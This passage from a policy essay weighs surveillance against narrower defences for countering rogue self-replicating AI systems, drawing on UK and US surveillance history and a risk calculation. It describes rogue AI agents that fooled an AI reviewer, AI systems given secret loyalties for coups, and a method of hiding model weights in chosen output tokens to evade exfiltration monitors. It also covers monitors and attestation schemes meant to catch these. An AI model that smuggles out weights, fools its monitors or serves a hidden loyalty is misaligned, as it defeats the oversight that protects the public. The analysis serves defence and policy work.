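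This fits Koops's definition only partly. The Act had made clear who its main users would be, so the councils hadn't taken over somebody else's system. But the review found that the extent of their access surprised some people and caused others significant concern. The Office of Surveillance Commissioners' *Annual Report of the Chief Surveillance Commissioner* (2009) explains that the official who inspected these operations at the time had no power of enforcement and could not decide whether an authority should use covert surveillance.

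In 2012, Parliament tightened the rules by requiring councils to get a magistrate's approval and by limiting their use of directed surveillance to offences that carry a prison sentence of at least six months. Directed surveillance mostly means secretly watching a person outside their home. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) now oversees these powers. Comparing the 2009 report with IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) shows how much their use has fallen.

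| Who authorised directed surveillance | 2008–09 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police and other law enforcement | 16,118 | 5,627 | 5,154 |
| Councils, prisons and other public bodies | 9,894 | 1,481 | 660 |

Councils accounted for 206 of the 660 authorisations in 2024. If Big Brother Watch's count is comparable, councils had been carrying out about 4,300 operations a year, so their use fell by about 95 per cent. But law enforcement's use also fell, by 68 per cent, although the new restrictions did not apply to it. The 2012 law probably helped, but it was not the only cause. IPCO's *Annual Report 2017* suggests that councils were also working more closely with the police and had less money. The commissioner feared that the public might soon worry that some authorities were using surveillance too little.

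As directed surveillance fell, councils' authorisations to obtain communications data rose from 212 in 2020 to 418 in 2024. This data can show who owns a phone number and when it called another. Law enforcement's authorisations rose from about 239,000 to 332,000 over the same period. These figures don't prove that officials replaced one method with the other, but they are a reason to be cautious about saying a power has been cut back because one of its uses has declined.

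### Chemical and nuclear inspections

International weapons inspections have stayed much closer to their original purpose. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, inspectors visit chemical plants that governments have declared, and the plants' operators can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. A member country that suspects another of cheating can also demand a short-notice inspection of a site there, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

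Nuclear inspections expanded openly rather than through function creep. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency was inspecting its declared sites. The agency responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gave inspectors more information and access to more places. But each government had to accept it separately, and some never did. Requiring consent meant that some of the countries that worried others most could refuse.

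Inspection powers can be put to other uses. In 1999, newspapers reported that American intelligence had taken advantage of United Nations weapons inspectors' right to bring equipment into Iraq, using the inspections as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military.

The inspections probably stayed fairly narrow because the inspected governments knew about them, had lawyers and diplomats, and had to agree to any changes. Inspectors also looked for materials that only a limited number of sites could produce or use. The people whose phone records the NSA collected had none of these protections. Monitoring a few hundred declared data centres would be more like a chemical inspection, while monitoring home computers would be more like collecting phone records.

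In the two cases where legislatures cut powers back, outsiders had learned how officials were using them. Poor results also made the powers easier to give up, since ending a programme that has never stopped an attack takes away little protection. Four well-known cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest a difficulty for an AI enforcer meant to prevent outbreaks. If ten years pass without one, supporters will say the enforcer is working and critics will say nobody needed it. PCLOB could check individual counterterrorism investigations to see whether phone records had helped. Reviewers could likewise examine the replicators an enforcer had caught, but not those it had supposedly deterred.

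### What AI enforcement would change

Large surveillance systems have usually collected far more than their staff could read. Suppose the people in a country of 100 million each produce 10,000 words of calls and messages a day. At 250 words a minute, reading it all would take more than eight million people working eight-hour days. At 10 cents per million tokens, AI models could read the same trillion words for about $133,000 a day, or less than $50 million a year. The amount of text and the price are assumptions, but even if reading cost ten times as much, a large government could easily pay for it.

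A shortage of analysts therefore no longer protects data that a government has already collected, so limits on collection and retention matter more. The NSA, for example, could keep phone records for five years. If better AI became available in the fourth year, it could search the records from the previous three years, even though nobody could have analysed them all when they were collected.

AI could also remove the need for people who might refuse an order or tell the public about it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought point out that anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials. They describe three ways advanced AI could reduce that need. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could give an AI system a secret loyalty that survives testing and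 takes effect after others depend on it. A small group could also keep the most capable AI systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone else.

An enforcer would be especially useful to such a group because it would already have access to other people's machines and permission to shut down AI systems on them. Whoever controlled it could also gradually change what counted as "rogue", which would be function creep in Koops's sense. The word might at first mean an AI system that nobody controls. Officials might then extend it to unregistered systems, and later to systems whose owners have lost their licences. If an opposition party used an unlicensed AI system to organise its campaign, the enforcer could then delete that system as rogue without any change to the enforcer's own software.

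AI enforcement could also make some abuses harder. Human officials can be frightened or bribed, and they sometimes look up former partners out of curiosity. An AI enforcer could keep a record of every search, and its makers could train it to refuse unlawful orders no matter who gave them. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules of this kind, audits for secret loyalties, and shared access to advanced AI among several institutions. These protections would help a great deal if they worked, but they depend on who can retrain the enforcer or replace it with a more obedient model. Whoever has that power may be able to override a model's refusal, whereas a human official who refuses an order can resign and warn others.

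Human oversight would also have trouble keeping up. Figures from Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) show that judicial commissioners considered about 7,200 warrants and similar requests for approval in 2024 and refused 13. They asked for more information in 93 cases, and the low number of refusals may be because most applications were good. But the agencies were applying at a pace that people could review. Requests for communications data had risen by 31.5 per cent since 2020, while IPCO's budget for 2025–26 was about 4 per cent lower than the year before. In 2023, the Foreign Secretary denied the commissioner access to certain documents, and the commissioner did not get them until September 2024.

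An enforcer that made thousands of searches a minute would need overseers with their own AI systems. If the enforcer's developer also built those systems, they might miss the same abuses. If a minister could withhold documents from a senior judge for a year, the overseers would also need access that the government could not cut off.

### How control could become permanent

The American phone-records programme lasted a long time, but people could still end it. Journalists could publish what Snowden gave them, senators could demand an investigation, and Congress could change the law. Lock-in would require people to lose such options. A surveillance system could take them away if it helped those in power identify journalists' sources, stop opponents from organising, and replace the officials who would otherwise have carried out a new government's orders.

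Past dictatorships have also had weaknesses that surveillance could not fix. Rulers die, their successors quarrel or change course, and officials stop believing in the cause. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task at least as well as people, could remove these weaknesses. An institution could store a detailed description of its goals, or an AI system that understood them, and keep many copies to repair any errors. It could then check each new generation of AI systems against the original. If AI systems did all the work, the institution would not depend on the loyalty of human successors.

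They conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years. This is a claim about technical feasibility, not a forecast, and it depends on the institution being too powerful for any rival or rebellion to overthrow. The institution might preserve something good, such as a constitution that protected minorities, but people who later discovered a mistake in that constitution might be unable to correct it.

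An enforcer that only removed worms from TV boxes would be nowhere near this powerful, but one that met the no-escape standard everywhere would be much closer, because it would have to be able to stop any unauthorised AI system on Earth. It could use the same ability to stop any AI system that might help people resist it. Forethought's nightwatchman would have a similar advantage by design.

Dependence could cause a milder kind of lock-in. Suppose an enforcer has protected a country's computers for twenty years, and companies have stopped paying for their own security. A new government might dislike the surveillance but be unable to turn it off without exposing hospitals and power stations to attack. Nobody would have seized power, and the surveillance could in principle be ended, but each year that other defences were neglected would make ending it more expensive. Keeping those defences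 in use would preserve the option of ending the programme and provide protection if the enforcer failed.

### The dispute over the Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Critics of Bostrom's paper have argued that the surveillance he describes could itself cause catastrophes. A state can protect people from dangerous inventions only if it stays in power, so it has a reason to suppress dissent even if its leaders want to prevent disaster. Omohundro and Bostrom apply the same reasoning to AI systems. The critics add that governments have already killed enormous numbers of their own people, while many of the inventions Bostrom fears remain hypothetical. A worldwide surveillance state would also probably keep nuclear weapons and advanced AI for itself, which would give anyone who wanted to do great harm a strong reason to work for it.

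Some objections would apply even if the operators were honest and competent. People who know they are being watched may avoid unusual ideas and lawful but unpopular causes. Medine similarly expected that collecting phone records would discourage sources from calling journalists and members from contacting advocacy groups. If the system seemed reliable, governments might also neglect vaccines, backups and other defences that would be useful if it missed something.

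Bostrom's defenders reply that many critics mistake an analysis for a recommendation. Bostrom says that the protection surveillance offers is a reason in its favour, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He also discusses the dangers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković defends Bostrom on this point, though he worries about the policies himself. He reads Bostrom as accepting more totalitarian potential only in proportion to the size of the threat.

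That is a fair defence of the paper, but proportionality is hard to put into practice. A government can adjust surveillance as its estimate of the threat changes only if it can dismantle what it has built. The American and British cases show that democracies sometimes can, after a decade or more. A state that had used its powers to weaken the press and the opposition might not be able to.

Ćirković worries that surveillance could increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. After Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, she comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the people who would try to destroy civilisation. Growing surveillance could then increase the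 number of dangerous people, which would seem to justify further surveillance.

The mechanism is plausible, but his main illustration is fictional, and he doesn't estimate how large the effect might be. It also applies to replicators only indirectly, through people who resent the enforcer and might deliberately release replicators or hide them on their own computers. These people would be harder to detect than paid helpers because they would need no payments.

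Another criticism is that a surveillance state would slow down the inventions that could protect people. If every black ball in Bostrom's urn has a matching white one, such as a vaccine for an engineered virus, the danger comes from drawing the black ball first. Drawing several balls at once would reduce that danger, because some pairs would come out together. But a powerful state might prefer to draw as few as possible, because new industries also create rivals to its power.

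The urn model supports this argument less than it first appears to. With 100 balls in the urn and one drawn at a time, a given black ball has a 50 per cent chance of appearing before its antidote. If people draw ten at a time, the chance falls only to about 45 per cent. The antidote must also be deployed after it is drawn, and a vaccine has to reach billions of people, while a virus may need only one person to release it.

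Faster progress would shorten the time between a danger and the defense against it, but it would also bring the danger sooner. The criticism is therefore more convincing as an argument about the direction of progress, specifically that governments should not obstruct protective work. An enforcer that treated studying replicating AI as a suspicious step toward building it could delay research on how to stop it. Ćirković similarly wants researchers to map which technologies are likely to be dangerous, so that governments can avoid those technologies instead of watching everyone who might use them.

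### Comparing the two risks

A simple calculation can show how small the risk of abuse would have to be for surveillance to be worthwhile. The numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody has good estimates of either risk. Let r be the yearly chance of a catastrophe without surveillance, e the share of that risk that surveillance removes, and a the yearly chance that surveillance leads to permanent abuse. If a catastrophe does harm C and permanent abuse does harm A, surveillance does more good than harm when

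e × r × C > a × A.

If r is 0.5 per cent and surveillance removes 80 per cent of it, surveillance lowers the yearly risk of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points. If permanent abuse would be just as bad as the catastrophe, surveillance breaks even when the yearly chance of such abuse is also 0.4 per cent. Over 50 years, that yearly chance adds up to about 18 per cent (1 − 0.996^50 ≈ 0.18).

On these numbers, someone who thinks a worldwide surveillance system has a one in three chance of becoming permanently abusive within 50 years should reject it, while someone who puts the chance at one in twenty should accept it, at least if they count no other drawbacks. Ordinary losses of privacy, wrongful shutdowns and running costs would all lower the break-even point.

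The answer changes a great deal if people could recover from one of the harms. Suppose a harm people can recover from is one-tenth as bad as a permanent one.

| Catastrophe | Abuse of surveillance | Yearly chance of abuse at which surveillance breaks even | The same chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Permanent | 0.4% | 18% |
| Reversible | Permanent | 0.04% | 2% |
| Permanent | Reversible | 4% | 87% |
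| Reversible | Reversible | 0.4% | 18% |

If the catastrophe would be human extinction and people could overthrow an abusive government within a few decades, surveillance could be worthwhile even if abuse were very likely. If an outbreak would cause a terrible decade but the abuse would never end, a 2 per cent chance of abuse over 50 years would cancel the benefit of surveillance. Most of the rogue replicators that researchers have described so far would be closer to the second case, since countries could replace infected machines and rebuild their networks. A replicator that could help someone make a pandemic virus could do irreversible harm.

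AI enforcement could move a country from one row of the table to another. Human officials may eventually refuse to continue an abuse, which gives some hope of reversing it. If AI systems do the work and remain loyal to whoever controls them, the same abuse is more likely to last. A government therefore can't apply a risk estimate based on the history of human agencies to an AI enforcer, even if both have the same legal powers.

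The calculation can also include Ćirković's vicious circle. If surveillance doubled the underlying risk of catastrophe to 1 per cent a year but still stopped 80 per cent of it, the remaining risk would be 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, and the yearly benefit would fall from 0.4 to 0.3 percentage points. Radicalisation alone would cancel the benefit only if it increased the underlying risk fivefold.

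How long the system lasts could matter more. Suppose the danger from replicators lasts ten years, until better security makes most machines hard to attack, but the surveillance system remains for 50. It would still prevent only about 4 percentage points of catastrophe risk in total, while the risk of abuse would accumulate for five times as long. The yearly chance of abuse would then have to be below about 0.08 per cent for the system to be worthwhile. An expiry date could keep the system from outlasting the danger, but Congress's two extensions of Section 215 show that this works only if the public and the people deciding on renewal know what is being renewed.

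The calculation so far also compares universal surveillance with doing nothing. If narrower measures could remove 60 per cent of the catastrophe risk, they would leave 0.2 per cent a year, and universal surveillance would reduce this only to 0.1 per cent. To be worthwhile, the extra surveillance would then have to add less than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of permanent abuse, or about 5 per cent over 50 years, compared with 18 per cent when the alternative was doing nothing.

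## Defences that need less surveillance

The amount of risk that narrower measures could remove depends on how much they slow replicators and how much harm the surviving copies could do. Governments and companies could make machines harder to break into, stop the strongest models from escaping, or check a single fact about a chip without seeing what else it does. They could also accept that a few replicators will always be at large. All of these options involve some monitoring, but they differ greatly in who is monitored.

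### Making machines harder to break into

If a dental practice installed security updates the day they came out, kept its X-ray machines on a separate network from its email, and used logins that expired every evening, a replicator would find it hard to get in or spread, and nobody would have to read the dentist's messages. Such measures, known as hardening, weaken the first step of the argument for surveillance, because a late response is much less likely to fail if outbreaks don't grow.

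If each copy of a rogue AI would make 10 more without any defences, but 95 per cent of the machines it can reach resist it, it makes 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 on average. The outbreak then dies out even if an enforcer catches nothing. If fewer machines resist, their resistance still reduces the coverage an enforcer needs. Each copy leaves b(1 − h)(1 − c) successors on average, where b is the number it would make with no defences, h is the share of machines that resist, and c is the enforcer's coverage.

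| Share of targets that resist | Coverage needed if each copy would make 10 more | Coverage needed if each copy would make 100 more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 80% | 98% |
| 80% | 50% | 95% |
| 95% | None | 80% |

These figures are based on the assumption that a copy wastes a turn whenever it meets a resistant machine. Code Red tried addresses so quickly that it could spread even though nearly all its attempts failed. The worm that Guan and colleagues built took much longer on each target, so failures delayed it far more. Hardening will help less if replicators learn to recognise resistant machines quickly and skip them.

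Logins that expire or that an administrator can cancel remove one of the easiest ways in. In Palisade's experiment, every target application stored login details for its machine. AI models also reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, in most cases by using basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

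In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI hacking tools, which they can combine with cheap open models. Its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), says that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the centre had seen. The attacks were also noisy and so easy to detect, though future tools might be quieter.

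People directed these attacks, but a replicator running an open model would probably have similar abilities. The finding covers only attacks the centre knew about, and the centre is less likely to learn of a quiet break-in through an unknown flaw. Many organisations also don't follow the advice. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* quotes the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that far too many significant incidents still happen because "the fundamentals are not in place".

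A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a less comforting result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It tested models on a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

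Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the test favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave them more initial access than AISI intended. The network had automated defences but no security staff to notice and respond to an attack. It was smaller than most company networks, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI still regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

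Both findings can be true, because they concern different attackers. The attacks the NCSC had seen exploited known weaknesses, and good practice could have prevented nearly all of them. The strongest models took over AISI's network, which followed many good practices but had nobody watching it. The gap between cheap tools and the strongest models may not last. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that open models trail the leading ones by four to six months, and that the NCSC expects them to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. The NCSC also warned against concluding that AI can already reliably break into any hardened organisation.

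A network can slow an outbreak even if it is eventually taken over. A replicator that needed 15.4 hours for each network could take over about 15 in the ten days that companies typically need to detect an intruder. If the owner removed it within eight hours, it usually wouldn't have time to take over another. These estimates are rough, because AISI measured how long the models took to take over a network, not how long they would need to install a working copy there. But they show why hardening works much better when someone is also looking for intruders.

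Hardening therefore still requires monitoring. New Zealand's NCSC advises organisations to assume attackers will get in, and to watch for suspicious behaviour on their networks and connected devices. This can mean that an employer records what an office worker's computer does all day. She loses some privacy, but the records can stay with the employer, and no central authority needs to combine them with her bank payments or her messages at home.

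A new flaw can quickly undo the benefit. Suppose the flaw lets a replicator into every machine that runs a popular program, and each copy would make 10 more. The outbreak can keep growing until 90 per cent of the machines have the fix. That takes 53 days if half of the remaining machines get the fix every 16 days, roughly the pace after Code Red, and 20 hours if half get it every six hours. The British centre now recommends installing fixes within hours, but at Palisade's fastest pace the number of copies could still double up to 22 times in 20 hours.

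Household devices are harder to protect, because the maker of an off-brand TV box may never issue an update, and the owner may never install one if it does. Governments could require manufacturers to support new devices for several years, but old ones would remain in use. Millions of neglected boxes could be a large refuge for any model small enough to run on them.

### Keeping the strongest models from escaping

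The most capable models are much easier to locate than a hijacked TV box, because their weights sit in the data centres of a few companies. If those weights never leave, a rogue replicator has to run a weaker model. Securing the weights also avoids much of the problem in the argument's third step, that rogue copies look like ordinary activity. Large transfers of open models are routine on the public internet, but a company can treat any unapproved transfer of its own secret weights as an emergency.

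In a 2024 report for RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of security for model weights. Level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and level 3 criminal groups and dishonest insiders. Level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable state agencies. The company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists 38 distinct ways to attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

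Level 5 is still mostly a goal. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a leader of a Level 5 task force said the group wanted to give American AI companies the option of deploying it within three years. The task force's members include AI companies, chip suppliers and data-centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues had given weight security a middle grade for technical readiness, meaning it would take significant effort to put into practice.

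An AI company's security depends on its suppliers as well as its own staff. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes an incident in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, on the day Anthropic began the model's limited release. Such access is much less serious than copying the model's weights.

Even a well-sealed data centre has to send answers to customers. A compromised server could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. For example, when two words fit a sentence about equally well, choosing one could stand for a 0 and the other for a 1. Customers would see normal text, and an accomplice who collected enough of it could reassemble the weights.

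Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested a way to limit how much of a model's weights a server can smuggle out in the model's output, in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens. If the company fixes the starting value, or seed, a second, trusted computer can rerun the same prompt and should get almost the same answer. If the server picks tokens to carry a secret, its output will differ from the rerun. Small rounding differences between chips also change some tokens, so an attacker can pass off some secret-carrying tokens as rounding differences.

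On one model with 30 billion weights, the method cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that, at that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days through a channel that could otherwise carry it in about a day. By then, the company might have found the attacker or released a better model. An attacker who controlled many servers could shorten the theft by leaking a different part of the model from each.

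A patient attacker might leave too little evidence in any one answer to trigger an alarm, so Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, added up evidence across many answers while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. When the attacker didn't know the seed, their monitor caught every simulated leak, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knew the seed did better, and on one model could hide about 0.03 bits in each token for 250 answers without being detected.

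At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens of answers, while leaking a 256-bit cryptographic key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or about 6,000 words. The method therefore protects a large weights file much better than it protects a key that might provide another way to unlock the file.

This kind of protection concentrates monitoring on AI developers. To rerun prompts, a company must keep some of its customers' conversations for a while, though it receives them anyway. To stop insiders, it has to vet employees, restrict what they can copy and record what they do. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have 5,000 technical researchers, which gives a rough idea of how many people would be monitored. These researchers would know about the monitoring when they took the job, unlike most people whose phone records the NSA collected.

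The same controls could also hide wrongdoing. An engineer who discovers that her company's enforcer is secretly loyal to its chief executive may be unable to take the evidence to a journalist. Strict secrecy around the best models also makes it easier for a small group to keep exclusive access to them, which Davidson and colleagues consider one way to seize power. Barnett and colleagues list protected channels for employees to report dangers, and consider them technically ready. The channels would need to lead outside the company to be much use against its management.

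Companies must monitor their AI agents too, and AI monitors can be easy to fool. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, an AI reviewer in METR's investigation suggested that an account of the Hugging Face attack was too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board". The board was the message board that the rogue agents had set up for themselves. A fixed limit on how much data can leave a building would be harder to fool, because it wouldn't depend on an AI system's judgment of why the data was leaving.

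None of these measures can recall a model whose weights are already public. Since open models trail the leading ones by only four to six months, perfect security at the leading companies might delay a dangerous ability by less than half a year. The delay would help if people used it to fix software, but it wouldn't remove the danger. Governments could extend it by restricting open releases, a measure that Barnett and colleagues also consider technically ready. But restrictions would take useful tools away from small companies and independent researchers, and would need agreement among the countries where developers release open models.

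Rivals could also build a similar model without stealing one. A separate RAND report finds that the ideas behind AI training are harder to protect than weights, because knowledge of them is spread among many people. Engineers take that knowledge with them when they change jobs, even if the weights stay on a guarded server.

### Checking one fact about a chip

A sniffer dog can show that a suitcase probably contains no explosives without anyone looking inside. Structured transparency applies this idea to computers, using technical and legal designs that let an inspector learn one agreed fact and nothing else. If it works, enforcement would need less surveillance than the fifth step of the surveillance argument assumes. An enforcer might need an answer from every large data centre but wouldn't need to see what each customer was doing.

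One design uses cryptographic proofs from the chips themselves:

1. The inspector and the data centre agree on a list of permitted programs. They record a fingerprint of each, which is a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a matching public key.
3. When a chip loads a program, secure hardware inside it computes the program's fingerprint.
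4. The inspector sends a new random number, and the hardware uses the secret key to sign that number together with the fingerprint.
5. The inspector checks the signature with the public key and compares the fingerprint with the list.

The inspector learns that a genuine chip loaded a permitted program. The random number stops the data centre from reusing an old answer. Customers' prompts, files and results stay hidden, and their names can be hidden too.

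A replicator could break into a permitted program after it had loaded, though, and the original fingerprint would still match. Software that can run any AI model would also run a rogue one, so the list would have to cover weights as well as programs. The inspector would then learn which models the data centre was using, and every new or modified model would need a new entry. Whoever decided which models belonged on the list could exclude a competitor or a critic.

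Another approach is to rerun a sample of the work. The data centre records each job's inputs, software and random seed, and a sealed computer trusted by both sides reruns jobs chosen at random. The inspector learns only whether the results match. The methods that Rinberg and colleagues developed for companies to check their own servers might help with this.

Sampling protects privacy well when the inspector is looking for widespread cheating. If 1 per cent of jobs are falsely declared, checking 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, even if the data centre runs 10 million. If only one job in a million is false, the inspector needs about three million checks for the same chance. Sampling therefore works well for detecting a large rogue population inside a data centre but poorly for finding a single copy. It also misses work that the operator never recorded, unless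 the inspector compares the declared jobs with the chips' total activity.

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could do better. It is a mathematical proof that a computation was correct, and the inspector can check it without seeing the inputs or repeating the work. But Rinberg and colleagues report that producing one for a language model the size of Llama 2 takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. At 500 seconds per token, a proof for a 300-word answer (about 400 tokens) would take more than two days.

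By late 2026, some of these technologies were more developed than others. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues judged periodic inspections and outside monitoring of data centres ready to use. They gave the same low grade to monitoring hardware in chips and to AI auditors, which might examine private material and report only violations. Rerunning had progressed further in the laboratory, where Rinberg, Ortega-Fernandez and their colleagues tested it on open models with between 3 billion and 32 billion weights. The method that adds up evidence across answers needs recalibrating when a company changes its software or receives different kinds of prompts, which would add work for an inspector visiting hundreds of sites.

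All these methods need the machine's owner to cooperate. An owner can refuse to answer the inspector, and older chips may have no suitable key. Someone with physical access to a chip can also spend months trying to extract its secret key. Verification would help most when the owner is honest and a replicator has broken in, because a missing or incorrect proof would warn both the owner and the inspector.

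Governments could still put pressure on owners who refuse to provide proof. Cloud companies and large networks could decline to connect to powerful machines without it, which would isolate places where a rogue AI might hide without anyone having to inspect them. That may be reasonable for a cluster of a thousand AI chips. Doing the same to home computers would cut off people with old machines and people who want to run software that no authority has approved, and would come close to the control Doctorow warned about. Isolation would also do little to stop copies from spreading among excluded machines that stayed connected to one another.

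The agreed question could also become broader over time. A chip that proves it isn't training a large model might, after a software update, have to prove that it isn't running an encrypted messaging program. Designers could make such changes harder by fixing the question in hardware or by requiring both the inspector and the owner to approve updates. But a question fixed in hardware couldn't be changed when a falling compute threshold made it useless.

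### Living with a few replicators

A government could use all these defences and still have some replicators at large. Under a policy of containment, it would accept this and try to keep them few and weak. Countries already live with other intruders. In the year to May 2026, the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations, and linked about three-quarters of them to states. Horne describes cyber security as an ongoing contest, which differs from trying to keep every attacker out.

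In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritise avoiding disaster over winning the race to advanced AI or slowing it down, partly by making AI infrastructure more resilient. Their proposal addresses conflict between states, so it doesn't show that rogue replicators are safe to tolerate. But it is an example of a strategy that assumes dangerous AI will exist and tries to limit what that AI can do.

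The argument's second step fails under containment, because a surviving copy can restart an outbreak only if its descendants can multiply. As shown earlier, the population stays limited while the reproduction number is below one. The government would need to know if that number began to rise, but it could learn a good deal without watching anyone's computer. It could run decoy machines with no real users, so that any program breaking into one is suspicious. If one in a thousand machines that replicators attack is a decoy, 3,000 randomly chosen attacks have a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one. A capable replicator might learn to recognise decoys, so the government would also need reports from companies and other victims.

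Containment also fits the bounded tasks that are safer to give an enforcer, such as clearing infected machines as people report them.

The policy is safe only while defenders stay well ahead, and having more chips doesn't guarantee that. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because autonomous defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker can try a hundred risky actions and needs only one to work, whereas a defender that crashes a hospital's servers while removing an intruder may do more harm than the intruder would have. Albergotti concludes from METR's experience that people can't yet count on friendly AI systems to counter rogue ones. That experience involved analysing transcripts after an attack, so it is weaker evidence of whether AI can find and fix software flaws before one.

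A stronger objection is that one capable survivor may be enough. Suppose 25 copies are at large on average, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then about 0.25 per cent a year, or roughly 12 per cent over 50 years, which few people would accept. If each copy's chance were 1 in 10 million, the 50-year risk would be about 1 in 8,000, and the harm from universal surveillance could easily be greater. These numbers are illustrative, but the risk depends on both factors, so a containment policy needs to limit what each copy can do as well as how many there are.

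Universal surveillance wouldn't fully meet this objection either. Someone can store a weights file on an unplugged drive, where no network monitor or chip meter can detect it, and run the model again years later. Thousands of people may already have downloaded any popular open model. An enforcer could try to stop each copy from running, but it couldn't guarantee that none survived.

Governments can instead guard what a surviving replicator would need to do irreversible harm. A replicator that knows how to make a dangerous virus still needs DNA, laboratory equipment and probably human help, and companies that sell DNA can check orders without knowing what else their customers do. Important actions can also require several people's approval. If a replicator has a 20 per cent chance of deceiving any one official, and three must agree independently, its chance of deceiving all three is 0.8 per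 cent. The chance would be higher if the same forged document could fool them all. These safeguards also help against human terrorists, but they work poorly against a danger that nobody has foreseen.

How much rogue replication a government tolerates should therefore depend on which model is loose. If tests showed that a small open model could steal processing time but give little help with weapons, a government could treat its copies much like other malware. A stolen leading model that could help build a biological weapon would justify a far more intrusive search, even for a single copy. A legislature could define in advance what counts as such an emergency, require a court to approve each extension of the search, and make officials delete unrelated data when the search ended.
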